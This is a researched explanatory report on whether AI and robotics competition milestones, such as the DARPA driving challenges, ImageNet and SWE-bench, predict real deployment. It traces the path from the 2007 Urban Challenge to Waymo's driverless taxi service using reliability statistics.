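# How Well Competition Milestones Predict When AI Capabilities Reach Real Use

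## What a competition milestone is and what counts as arrival

A competition milestone is a dated result, judged by published rules, on a task, course or data set that organisers designed. For example, a car might finish a race, or a program might name the objects in a large set of photographs. Journalists, investors and governments tend to take such a result as a sign that the ability will soon be in everyday use.

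Competition milestones sometimes predict when a capability will reach real use, but the record is uneven. On 3 November 2007 six driverless cars finished a mock-city course in California, which convinced the organiser, DARPA, that autonomous urban driving "could become a reality". The public then waited more than a decade for a driverless taxi. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and change software largely on their own, were in real use before they had mastered the standard test for them. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimates that by mid-October 2025 they had left traces in 15 to 19% of the projects on GitHub, the main site where programmers share code. Four months later the best score on that test, SWE-bench Verified, was still only 80.9%, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*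 (2026).

A milestone can come years before real use, or after it. How much a forecaster can learn from one depends on what the test required and how the forecaster defines the capability's arrival.

### Four families of tests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran three races for driverless vehicles. In the Grand Challenges of 2004 and 2005, it offered a prize for the fastest vehicle to cross more than 130 miles of desert within ten hours. Nobody won the $1 million prize in 2004, when the best entry covered about 7 miles. A year and a half later, five vehicles finished and Stanford University's team won $2 million. The Urban Challenge of 2007 added traffic and junctions, and the winner needed the best combination of speed and obedience to California's driving rules (DARPA, 2014).

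RoboCup is a yearly robot tournament, best known for soccer, that began in 1997. Its stated goal is for a team of humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup winners by 2050. AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) reports that the RoboCup Federation is now changing its leagues to get closer to that goal. A win in any given year means only that one robot team has beaten the other robot teams in its league, under rules the organisers have adapted for robots.

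The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest in image recognition, run by academic researchers from 2010 to 2017. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the main task, in which a program had to name what was in photographs gathered from the web, choosing from 1,000 categories. The organisers kept the correct answers secret, and the program with the fewest errors won. The most famous win came in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate drastically. According to *Academic Competitions* (Escalante and Kruchinina, 2023), AlexNet brought that type of network back into fashion.

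Agent benchmarks are sets of tasks for AI systems that act over many steps. A typical example is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI published in August 2024. The agent gets a problem reported in a real open-source software project and has to change the code to fix it. Automated tests then check whether the change works. A company runs the benchmark on its new model and reports the score when it announces the model. A "win" is the highest score so far, and there is no set date or prize.

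*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) defines competitions as requiring independent teams to make parallel attempts within a limited period, which excludes that last family. The difference matters little for forecasting, because a benchmark score is also a dated result under somebody's rules, and people draw the same conclusions from it.

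### Why organisers stage tests, and what it costs them

A competition is informative because everyone attempts the same thing at the same place and time. Outside competitions, research groups mostly report on their own robot, doing tasks they chose, in the lab where they built it. In *Robot Competitions* (2006), the roboticist Behnke complained of "proof by video" because a robot that works once on film may not work again, or may fail as soon as conditions are slightly less controlled.

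But for the comparison to be fair, the task has to stay the same. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) notes that even contests built around practical jobs, such as the German railway's challenge for station-cleaning robots, rely on structured, repeatable scenarios and therefore fall short of real working conditions. Fair rules also encourage teams to look for ways to exploit them. In robot soccer, a camera mounted on the foot makes it much easier to line up a kick, and bigger feet make a robot steadier, so the organisers have to make rules about both. *Robotics competitions as benchmarks for AI research* (Anderson, Baltes and Cheng, 2011) argues that this pushes entrants towards special-purpose machines that suit one rulebook, which is close to the narrow laboratory demonstration that competitions were supposed to replace.

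Money also limits what a competition can test. The 2005 desert race cost about $7.8 million on top of the prize and took more than 200 staff in its last two weeks, according to DARPA's (2006) report to Congress, and each of the 23 vehicles got only one run. ImageNet has more than a million photographs, and labelling every object in them was too expensive, so in the main task each photograph has a single correct label, however many things it shows. RoboCup's statement of aims, *Objective*, openly describes a similar compromise, with real-world complexity "in a limited world" that is kept small so that research groups can afford to take part.

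Safety measures also remove some of the difficulties of real use from a competition. In the 2005 race, a crew with an emergency-stop switch followed every vehicle. The race started at sunrise, and when one entry, a large truck called TerraMax, was still on the course at sunset, officials halted it to protect the crew behind it and let it finish the next morning. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that no vehicle had to drive the course in the dark. DARPA's report on the race lists nightfall among the conditions that can make the control problem intractable.

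Organisers also want an audience. DARPA called press coverage an essential part of the programme's impact, and hoped that a successful run would change the minds of soldiers and engineers. Spectators need a visible finish and a winner on the day, and what they enjoy does not always suit the research. Anderson and colleagues give the example of one RoboCup league, where robots use kicking devices and ball-spinning bars that make games fast and exciting but have no equivalent in human soccer. They also say that Sony's robot dogs stayed in the tournament long after Sony stopped making them, partly because the public found them cute.

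The need for entrants also limits how hard the task can be. Behnke advises organisers to make it hard but not too hard, because a hopeless challenge attracts nobody. This is sensible advice for running a contest, but it gives forecasters a reason for caution. It ties the difficulty of the test to what entrants can almost do already, and the job may require far more.

Memmesheimer and colleagues tried to avoid these simplifications. Between 2023 and 2025 their panel assessed three robots in a park, a pedestrian underpass and a public library, using measures adapted to each place and conditions that came closer to public operation each time. They learned a good deal about safety and how passers-by and robots interact, but largely gave up the ability to compare the robots numerically, which is the main reason for holding a competition.

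### Some terms for describing a test

In a static test, the system's actions do not affect its next input. In ImageNet, for example, a program that mistakes a wolf for a dog gets the same next photograph as a program that does not. In an interactive test, the actions of the system, or of an opponent or partner, change what it faces next. When a car hesitated at a junction in the Urban Challenge, for example, the other vehicles had moved a second later.

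RoboCup uses "static" differently from this report. Its comparison of chess with soccer lists chess as static, since the board does not change while a player thinks. Chess is still an interactive test in this report's sense, because the opponent's reply depends on the move. Some tests are also more interactive than others. A coding agent's test is interactive because the agent runs a command, reads the error message and tries something else, but usually no customer changes the request halfway through.

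A curated course is a test environment in which organisers have removed things that the real setting contains or added things that it lacks. In the desert races, DARPA supplied a corridor of several thousand satellite-navigation points, with the permitted width and speed along the way. Data sets can be curated too. When the ImageNet contest began asking programs to locate objects as well as name them, the organisers reasonably dropped categories such as "New Zealand beach", because it is hard to say where in a picture a beach begins and ends. Photographs taken outside the contest still include such scenes.

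External validity is how far a test result holds outside the test. It can be very low even when the testers follow their own rules correctly. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) collects 28 examples of AI systems whose test results were a poor guide to their usefulness. One was a widely installed hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's own validation but went on to miss 67% of sepsis cases. The paper uses these examples to support an argument, so they are good evidence that such gaps exist in several fields, but not of how common they are.

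### Arrival and lag

People who disagree about whether a technology "has arrived" often agree about all the facts. They have different events in mind. Three of these are worth keeping apart:

- Checked use is real use in which a person reviews or can correct what the system does.
- First unsupervised use is the date when the public or paying customers first rely on a system with no person checking it or standing by to take over.
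- Wide use is the date when a system does a large volume of the real work in many places.

The lag is the number of years from a milestone to one of these events, and it means nothing until one says which.

In an invented example, a robot wins a strawberry-picking contest in 2030. In 2031 a farm buys three of the robots and has a worker walk behind each one, removing unripe fruit and freeing the machine when it gets stuck. In 2040 a grower leaves the robots to pick overnight with nobody supervising on site or remotely. In 2050 robots pick half the strawberries in a dozen countries. The lag from the contest is one, ten or twenty years, depending on which event counts as arrival, so an enthusiast who says the contest gave one year's notice and a sceptic who says it came two decades early are both right. A safety regulator would mostly care about the unsupervised picking in 2040, and the pickers'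 union about the robots' share of the harvest in 2050.

The lag also depends on which milestone is chosen as the starting point. Every lag for driverless cars is two years longer when measured from the 2005 desert race than from the Urban Challenge. A lag can be negative. If the milestone is a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified, checked use of coding agents came first, because developers were already reading and accepting agents' code when the best scores were still well below that.

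Wide use is the least precisely defined of the three events, because someone has to decide how much use is enough. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* counts GitHub projects with only a handful of agent contributions as well as projects where agents helped with most of the changes. Whether its estimate of 15 to 19% amounts to wide use depends on which of these projects one wants to count. The value of a claim about wide use therefore depends on the figure given with it.

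### Three questions a milestone might answer

A staged test is best at showing that something is possible, because one genuine success is enough. William Whittaker, who led the winning team in 2007, told Electronic Design that "once the perception of what's possible changes, it never goes back". But a success only shows what is possible under the conditions tested. After the 2005 race, DARPA claimed conclusive proof that autonomous vehicles could cross rugged terrain at distances and speeds useful to an army. The race justified that claim only for desert tracks in daylight.

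Competitions are also fairly good at showing which method is best. Sculley and colleagues cite work in which researchers ran ImageNet programs on newly collected photographs and found that their ranking was remarkably close to the original one, despite years of heavy reuse of the same test data. DARPA found something similar in its own selection process. Its staff watched 118 vehicles drive a standard course of about 200 metres in the spring of 2005, and the scores correlated well with performance in the desert that October, though the agency gave no coefficient. Both findings show results carrying over from one organised test to another, which is easier than carrying over from a test to real use. Contests also rank whole systems, so when one robot beats another, Behnke points out, it is often unclear whether its vision, its decisions or its motors made the difference.

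None of the four families was designed to predict when a capability will be in use, though that is what people most often want to learn from them. A finishing time or an error rate doesn't show what the system costs, who pays when it fails, or how often it would fail over a million repetitions. Organisers have tended to be more careful about this than their audiences. In *RoboCup*, the competition's founding paper, Kitano, Asada and colleagues expected the soccer goal to take "decades of efforts, if not centuries", and did not expect a soccer-playing robot to have much economic effect in itself. The later target of 2050 is based on an analogy with earlier projects, such as the fifty years between the first digital computers and a machine that beat the world chess champion.

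DARPA was also careful. It wrote in its 2006 report that a vehicle able to operate safely in all environments "remains a challenge", and named city streets with people around as the hard case. The report's only target date for deployment was set before the races, when Congress made it a goal in the defence act for fiscal year 2001 that a third of the armed forces' operational ground combat vehicles be unmanned by 2015. The desert race results had no bearing on that date, and the armed forces missed it.

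## Curated courses: what the DARPA driving challenges supplied and left out

Over DARPA's three races, held within less than four years, the best driverless vehicles went from covering about 7 miles of empty desert to about 60 miles of streets where other cars were moving. Driverless cars then took longer to reach ordinary traffic than the few years this pace suggested, partly because of what DARPA gave the vehicles and what it kept off the course.

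### From 7 miles to 60

The first race was to run from Barstow, California, to Primm, Nevada. *Caroline*, an account of a German entry in the 2007 race, gives the distance as about 142 miles (Rauskolb, Berger and colleagues, 2014). Carnegie Mellon University's Sandstorm got the furthest of the fifteen vehicles but stopped about 135 miles short of Primm. DARPA responded by making the 2005 race harder to enter. Each team had to send in a video before officials would visit to watch its vehicle on DARPA's standard course. The field shrank from 195 applicants to 43 at a qualifying event and 23 in the race. Stanford's Stanley was the fastest of the five finishers, covering the 131.6 miles in 6 hours 53 minutes.

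The desert course was rough but required little judgement about other traffic. DARPA supplied the route, kept it clear of moving obstacles and let nobody drive it in advance, as Urmson, Baker and colleagues explain in *Autonomous Driving in Traffic* (2009). In a press release published by Fierce Electronics as *"Junior" Joins DARPA Urban Challenge*, Stanford's Sebastian Thrun said that it hadn't really mattered in 2005 whether an obstacle was a rock or a bush, because the vehicle would drive around it either way. Even the decisive overtaking manoeuvre involved only one moving vehicle. When Stanley caught up with H1ghlander, a rival from Carnegie Mellon, officials paused H1ghlander, and Stanley "passed an inert vehicle", as Urmson put it in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2015).

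For 2007, DARPA moved the race to a disused air force base in Victorville, California, and added traffic. Of 89 applicants, 35 reached an eight-day qualifying event with three courses. On the first, vehicles had to merge into and across two-way traffic. The second ran 2.8 miles past parked cars and road obstacles to an assigned parking space. The third had four-way stops, followed by blocked roads that forced the vehicle to turn round and find another way. DARPA reported that the robots hit only one of the traffic cars during the eight days.

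Eleven vehicles reached the final on 3 November, and officials had removed almost half of them by mid-morning. TerraMax, the truck that had spent a night on the desert course in 2005, malfunctioned in a car park, and officials stopped it just before it hit a building. The University of Central Florida's car left the road and ended up in a carport. Boss, Carnegie Mellon's converted Chevrolet Tahoe, won in 4 hours 10 minutes. Junior, Stanford's Volkswagen Passat, came second, 19 minutes behind.

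Six cars finished, which is how the day is usually summarized, but only three did so without human intervention, according to the Boss team's own account, *Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008). The other three needed minor help.

### Two files and an aerial photograph

Two days before the final, DARPA gave each team a digital map of the course. It listed the lanes, lane markings, stop signs, parking spaces and checkpoints, with satellite-navigation coordinates. The teams also got a detailed aerial photograph, which they could use to improve the map by hand. The Stanford team moved points that didn't match the photograph and added about 400 to the 629 lane points DARPA had supplied. *Junior* (Montemerlo, Becker and colleagues, 2008) reports that this work took one person three hours.

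A second file, which arrived five minutes before launch, listed the checkpoints the car had to visit, in order, and the car had to work out its own route between them. DARPA concluded that the teams had no prior knowledge of their missions and that this made it a truly autonomous test. That is fair for the choice of route, but every team had already studied the roads from above.

The map removed a problem that at least one team had prepared for. The Boss team had written software to estimate the shape of an unfamiliar road from kerbs, banks and obstacles. After seeing how closely DARPA had spaced its points and how clear the photograph was, the team decided it wouldn't need the software and left it switched off for the race.

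A car could not simply follow its map, because satellite positions drift and the map had errors. Junior compared the painted lines and kerbs its lasers detected with those on the map, and shifted its estimated position sideways until they matched. Corrections of a metre or more were common. Boss made similar corrections of up to 2.5 metres, and without them it would probably have spent much of the race off the road or in the wrong lane.

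DARPA also fixed problems on the spot. Just before the start, Boss lost its satellite signal. The team traced the problem to a giant television screen near the starting area, and officials switched it off. A car that loses its signal beside an advertising screen in a real city has to cope without that help.

### Deciding whose turn it is

A car on the course had to turn sensor readings into a picture of its surroundings, decide what the rules allowed, and choose a path. Boss did the first job mostly with lasers and radar, because its team thought direct measurements of distance and speed were more useful than camera images, which are richer but harder to interpret. This produced a simple picture containing a map of fixed obstacles, the car's position on the road, and a list of moving vehicles, which the software represented as rectangles.

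Boss's software had only a crude test for vehicles, counting an object as one only if it had moved recently and stood in a lane or a car park. As a result, Boss would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car while it tried to tell them apart. Junior's software detected movement by comparing two laser scans taken a moment apart and looking for objects in spaces that had just been empty. It could usually track a moving object after about three sightings.

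At a four-way stop in California, the driver who arrives first goes first. To apply this rule, Boss's software defined a box around each stop line, reaching 3 metres back along the lane, and recorded when a car's front bumper entered it. It then sorted the boxes by arrival time. To handle near ties, it treated cars on the right as having arrived about half a second earlier than they had. Boss moved off once its own box was first and the junction was clear.

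To cross a lane of moving traffic, Boss needed a gap. The software first worked out how long a gap it required:

T_required = T_action + T_delay + T_spacing

Here T_action is the time needed to get through the junction from a standstill, T_delay is the longest lag in Boss's systems, and T_spacing is a safety margin between vehicles. When Boss was joining a lane, the software also allowed time to get up to speed. It then calculated each approaching car's arrival time by dividing the car's distance from the crossing point by a deliberately high estimate of its speed. Boss could go only if the shortest arrival time in every lane had exceeded T_required for a full second.

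Suppose crossing takes 4 seconds, the delay is half a second and the margin is 2 seconds, so Boss needs 6.5 seconds. A car 80 metres away travelling at 10 metres per second will arrive in 8 seconds, so Boss may go. If the same car is 60 metres away, it will arrive in 6 seconds and Boss has to wait.

The margins were hard to choose. Junior had been too hesitant in qualifying, so its team reduced the distances it required for a merge. During the final, Junior turned left in front of a robot travelling at 20 mph, so closely that officials following the other robot paused it. DARPA later ruled that Junior had broken no rule, but the team called the merge "definitely suboptimal".

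Once Boss was free to move, its software generated several possible paths to points a fixed distance ahead, some in the middle of the lane and some to either side. It scored each path on its smoothness, its distance from obstacles and its distance from the centre of the lane, and the car followed the best one. In car parks, which have no lanes to follow, the software searched through combinations of position, heading and speed until it found a path to the parking space. If Boss failed to advance 10 metres in 90 seconds, the software tried a series of recovery manoeuvres that grew riskier with each failure.

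### What DARPA kept off the course

DARPA simplified or removed many of the conditions of city driving in its Urban Challenge. In *Autonomous Driving-5 Years after the Urban Challenge*, Berger and Rumpe (2014), two members of the team behind the German car Caroline, review the research done on those conditions since the race and point out that the course had no pedestrians. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), a joint study by two of the finalist teams, gives the clearest account of the officials' powers to intervene.

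| Condition | What DARPA did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Other moving vehicles | Kept them out of the vehicles' way in 2005, added them in 2007 | Urmson |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Excluded both | Berger and Rumpe |
| Traffic lights and signs | Did not require vehicles to detect either | Berger and Rumpe |
| Weather and traffic density | Tested neither varied weather nor dense traffic in the 2007 final | Urmson and colleagues |
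| Speed | Capped it at 30 mph in 2007, and lower in many places | Montemerlo and colleagues |
| Human drivers | Hired professionals for the 30 traffic cars, which had safety cages and racing seats | DARPA |
| Parking | Guaranteed that the assigned space would be empty | Urmson and colleagues |
| Danger and deadlock | Had an official follow each robot, able to pause or disable it by radio | Fletcher and colleagues |

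A forecaster should not simply count the rows, because the omissions differ in kind. Some made the existing problem smaller, so better sensors and more computing power would close much of the gap. Others removed a problem that the 2007 software had no way to represent.

Higher speed mostly makes the same driving task harder. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 60 mph needs about four times the distance it needs at 30 and has to detect obstacles much further away. The sensors of the day were not good enough for that. The Boss team complained that even their best laser scanner was too coarse at long range. But the calculation at a junction is the same at higher speeds, with different numbers.

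Weather is also mainly a problem of degree, though a serious one. In qualifying, Boss backed off a kerb and raised a cloud of dust, which its software classified as a solid obstacle. The car turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute before it moved again. Rain or snow could produce false obstacles like that for hours. But Caroline gave DARPA officials a successful demonstration when a huge thunderstorm struck San Antonio, so bad weather did not stop every car of that generation.

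Traffic lights mainly add a recognition problem, because once a car has found the light and read its colour, the rule it has to follow is simple. Berger and Rumpe describe a solution that researchers had worked out by 2011, in which the map stores the position of each light so that the software knows where in the camera image to look. Lens flare and heavy rain still caused trouble, but recognising the lights was a well-defined engineering task.

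The 2007 cars could predict traffic because traffic keeps to lanes. Boss's software assumed that a vehicle on a road would follow its lane, and it considered each branch where the lane divided. This approach doesn't work for pedestrians, who don't follow lanes. Someone standing at the kerb may be waiting for a friend or about to cross, and may or may not have noticed the car. A better map or a more exact measurement of the person's position doesn't help much, because what the person does next depends on their intentions.

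The cars were also poorly equipped to recognise pedestrians. Junior's lasers could detect a pedestrian as an obstacle, but its team had run no experiments with pedestrians or cyclists. The laser system in the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) car classed an object as moving only if it exceeded 3 metres per second. People walk at about half that speed, so the system would have treated someone walking across the road as a fixed object.

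Boss's gap calculation works on a busy road as long as a gap eventually appears. When none does, human drivers read each other's intentions and negotiate, slowing a little to let someone in or catching another driver's eye and waving. The Boss team called driving "a social activity" for this reason. They also noticed that the human drivers in their tests soon learned to guess what the robot was doing, and suggested that people might adapt to robots rather than the other way round. That is possible, but these were professional drivers on a closed course who knew which cars were robots, so they probably adapted more easily than ordinary drivers would.

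The course may have been harder than a real street in one respect, because ten of the other vehicles were experimental robots. One drove towards Junior with its left wheels over the centre line, and another pulled out in front of Junior at a traffic circle. Stanford's software had a special state for cars that moved out of turn at a four-way stop. The test therefore included erratic driving, though it came from faulty software rather than impatience or distraction.

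Officials could stop a vehicle during the race, and this may have hidden as much as the absence of pedestrians did. Junior spent 1 hour 18 minutes of the day paused, including about 26 minutes when DARPA held it back because other vehicles nearby were stuck. The team had built elaborate routines for escaping traffic jams, but these hardly ran in the final, largely because the organisers kept pausing the car whenever it met one. Montemerlo and colleagues admitted that it was unclear whether their robot, or any other in the race, would have behaved sensibly in lasting congestion.

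Pauses could help or hurt a car. In qualifying, one happened to clear a software error that was making Boss reverse. In the final, another stopped Boss mid-swerve, so close to a concrete barrier that it took about a minute to free itself. Finishing times in the 2007 race therefore depended partly on decisions made by people with radios.

### The MIT–Cornell collision

About four and a half hours into the final, MIT's Talos and Cornell University's Skynet bumped sides at low speed while trying to use the same lane. Neither suffered more than scrapes, and both finished. The two teams then compared the logs from both cars, so this is one of the best-explained failures of the day.

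Fletcher and colleagues found three contributing causes. The software had trouble matching new sensor readings to objects it was already tracking, so it missed slow-moving vehicles and registered obstacles that did not exist. It also failed to anticipate what the other car would do. When planning a path, it gave too much weight to staying in lane and too little to how close the other car was.

The threshold of 3 metres per second explains much of Talos's difficulty with slow vehicles. Talos's changing viewpoint as it drove could make parked cars and walls appear to move, so the engineers set the threshold high to suppress these false alarms. The software marked the road ahead of another vehicle as off limits only if that vehicle was moving faster than the threshold. It treated slower vehicles as obstacles to steer around and predicted no path for them. An hour and a half before the crash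 with Skynet, Talos had touched Caroline, which was rolling slowly towards it. Talos had kept adjusting its path to squeeze past what its software represented as a stationary object.

Earlier in the day, a human driver handled the same uncertainty differently. Skynet had stopped on the wrong side of the road after trying to overtake. Another robot, Ben, stayed on the road and got past it. The official following Ben drove onto the kerb to get by, although there was enough room on the road. Fletcher and colleagues read this as the driver leaving space for whatever Skynet might do next.

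The collision suggests that handling pedestrians would have taken more than giving the 2007 cars another item to detect. The cars were already weak at anticipating intentions on a course with only vehicles and low speeds.

### What the design got right

None of this means the races were badly designed. Putting pedestrians in front of eleven experimental robots would have been indefensible, as the close calls between the robots showed. DARPA also improved the test each time. After the failure of 2004, it screened entrants properly. After the vehicles showed in 2005 that they could cross empty country, it added the moving traffic that the desert course had lacked.

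In *A Perspective on Emerging Automotive Safety Applications* (2008), McBride, Ivan and colleagues, who led another finalist team with engineers from Ford, offer a rough way to compare the last two races. If failures occur at random at a constant rate of α per mile, the chance of finishing a course of x miles is e^(−αx). In 2005, five of 23 finalists finished the 132-mile course, which gives a rate of 0.012 failures per mile. In 2007, six of 11 finished 60 miles, which gives 0.010. Both rates are close to one failure every 100 miles. The samples are tiny, as the team stressed, and officials helped some of the 2007 finishers. Counting only the three that needed no help raises the 2007 rate to about 0.022. Even so, a failure rate of the same order on a much more demanding course is real progress, and it is hard to attribute to stricter selection, because about one applicant in eight reached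 the final in both years.

The 2007 race also provided valuable evidence that a computer could follow traffic rules among other moving cars for several hours. DARPA estimated that Junior met about 200 other vehicles during the race. Junior hit nothing and, according to DARPA, broke no traffic rules.

Within a year of the race, the Boss team had named pedestrians, traffic lights, varied weather and dense traffic as work still to be done, and the Stanford team had published a similar list. A forecaster in 2008 could therefore have seen, without inside knowledge, how the course differed from a city.

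The Boss team tested their car against a playbook of more than 250 driving situations, from stopping at a stop sign to getting through a jammed junction. This worked well for a race whose rules they knew in advance. They also warned that it would probably not be enough for a car on the market, because it is too easy to "teach to the test" and build a car that handles every situation in the playbook but fails in a more varied world.

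## From one clean run to millions of miles: reliability and driverless taxis

A taxi company needs to know how often its cars will fail over millions of miles. The Urban Challenge gave each car a single run of about 60 miles, which provides almost no evidence about that.

### What 360 miles can show

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing in every mile. Its chance of getting through one mile is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If it does get through n miles, a tester can ask how high p could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record less than 5% likely. The highest value left satisfies

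(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after n miles without a failure a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n per mile, but cannot claim a lower rate with the same confidence.

The six finishers of 2007 drove about 360 miles in total. Three divided by 360 is one failure per 120 miles, so the race could not have shown that the cars were more reliable than that. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would have a failure about twice a week. Even one failure per 120 miles is generous, because it treats six different cars as one system, ignores the five that dropped out, and counts the three finishers that needed help as if they had driven cleanly. The other three finishers drove 180 miles, which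 only rules out rates worse than one failure per 60 miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, compares driverless cars with human drivers, using the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least that safe. That is about 760,000 times the distance the six finishers covered together. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

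That is the minimum, because a single death would lengthen the test. Measuring the death rate takes far longer than showing that it is below a given limit. To get within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, a tester needs to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock point out that as the cars get safer, their safety becomes harder to measure.

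Less serious events are easier to test for because they are more common. Police recorded 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so about 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that a car matches that rate. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles by 2015, with 11 crashes and no deaths. Under the rule of three, that record was compatible with a death rate about 200 times the human one. Almost all of those miles also had a trained driver ready to take over.

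In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, one critic asked why the imaginary fleet should have only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. The arithmetic is right, but a company with 100,000 cars on the road has already deployed them, so the evidence would arrive too late to help with the decision to launch. Lorenzo Strigini, whom Jones (2025) quotes in the same exchange, pointed out that the calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes during the test, a problem that a bigger fleet doesn't solve. Developers change their software all the time, and strictly speaking the mileage count starts again from zero with each new version.

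### Why the last failures take the most driving

Suppose a car mishandles three situations. On average, it meets a double-parked van every 100 miles, a police officer directing traffic every 10,000 miles, and a mattress in the road every million miles. Test drivers will discover the problem with the van on the first day. After engineers fix it, the car fails about once in 10,000 miles, and after they fix how it responds to police officers, about once in a million. The fleet then has to drive a million miles, on average, to meet one mattress. After engineers fix that problem too, the fleet has to drive another three million miles without a failure before anyone can be 95% confident that the car fails less than once per million miles.

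A real car meets a great many rare situations, and the same reasoning puts a limit on how fast testing can remove them. A fault that shows itself λ times per mile has a chance of e^(−λn) of staying hidden for n miles. On average it therefore adds λe^(−λn) to the failure rate that remains after those miles. This is largest when λ is 1/n, where it comes to about 0.37/n. If the software began with N faults, the expected failure rate after n miles of testing is at most

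0.37 × N/n

With 1,000 faults and a million miles of testing, the engineers can count on no better than one failure per 2,700 miles, and they need ten million miles to count on one per 27,000. The formula describes the worst case but optimistically assumes that engineers repair every fault perfectly the first time it appears, so real programmes may do better or worse. It still explains why a forecaster could not extend the line from 7 miles in 2004 to 60 miles in 2007. Fixing the common faults early produces rapid progress, but after that each tenfold improvement can take ten times as much driving as the one before.

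Developers can reduce the amount of driving needed to test reliability. Waymo (2023), the company that grew out of Google's project, lists reconstructions of fatal crashes and collision-avoidance tests alongside its road miles. Engineers can repeat a rare event as often as they like this way, but someone first has to know or imagine that it can happen.

### From a Google project to a million rides a month

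Google started its self-driving project in 2009. By September 2012 it had a dozen cars and 300,000 miles of driving. In December 2018 the project, by then a separate company called Waymo, began charging for rides in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona, with a trained driver behind the wheel. In October 2020 it opened the Phoenix service to the public with nobody in the driver's seat.

Growth was slow at first. Waymo's public count of driverless miles begins in September 2020, according to the file names in Waymo (2025), and the company announced its first million in February 2023. Its service then grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) put the total at more than 220 million driverless miles by the end of March 2026, and three months later it was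 271.3 million. Google's test drivers took about six years to drive 1.3 million miles. In the spring of 2026, the driverless fleet covered that distance every two or three days, so it encountered rare situations far more often than the test drivers had.

In September 2026 Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026) in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. That month the company began admitting riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 US cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas and reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each, which total at least 3,600 cars, a third of them around San Francisco.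 Waymo kept waiting lists in San Diego and Tampa until 14 October, so its service there was not open to everyone at first.

Baidu's Apollo Go is the largest Chinese service. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that by October 2026 it had reached 30 cities and driven more than 390 million kilometres autonomously, about 34 million of them in the third quarter. These figures are not directly comparable with Waymo's. The 30 cities include some, such as London, where Apollo Go is still testing, and the "autonomous" kilometres may include some with a safety driver on board. Even on this broader count, Apollo Go's 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) were fewer than the 33.3 million miles Waymo drove in California alone in the same quarter.

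By April 2025, Waymo was providing a million driverless rides a month across several cities, which is the table's threshold for wide use. If wide use instead means a noticeable share of all driving, nobody has come close. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and at its pace in the spring of 2026 Waymo accounted for about one mile in 15,000.

| Kind of use | Event | Date | Years after the 2007 race | Years after the 2005 race |
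|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked use | Paid rides with a trained driver at the wheel | December 2018 | 11 | 13 |
| First unsupervised use | Public rides with nobody at the wheel | October 2020 | 13 | 15 |
| Wide use | A million driverless rides a month | By April 2025 | 17 | 19½ |

A looser definition of checked use would shorten the first lag. In 2015, eight years after the Urban Challenge, Audi was selling a car that could do most of the driving in slow, heavy motorway traffic while the owner supervised. But the car could do only a small part of what the race had tested.

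### Remote helpers and chosen streets

When the software in one of Waymo's driverless cars cannot determine how to proceed, the car stops and a remote staff member reviews the situation and sends it guidance. This happened 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four times per 100 rides and roughly once every 200 miles.

This is surprisingly close to the 2007 cars' rough rate of one failure every 100 miles. But a car that got stuck in the Urban Challenge could lose its place in the race, whereas a Waymo car that gets stuck waits for advice and carries on, and the passenger arrives a little late. Remote assistance therefore turns many failures into delays, but it doesn't help if the software doesn't detect the mistake, if the mistake causes a crash within half a second, or if the car can't wait safely.

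Since the helpers give advice and don't stand by to take the controls, October 2020 still counts as the first unsupervised use. Under a stricter standard that allows no human help, unsupervised use hasn't happened yet.

The other support is the service area. Before opening in a new city, Waymo maps its streets and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that it planned to do this in Germany. In effect, Waymo sets the course and supplies the map, as DARPA did for the racers. But Waymo's course includes pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, and the company can enlarge it when ready or shrink it. In 2026 Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months, then returned to them gradually from the end of July.

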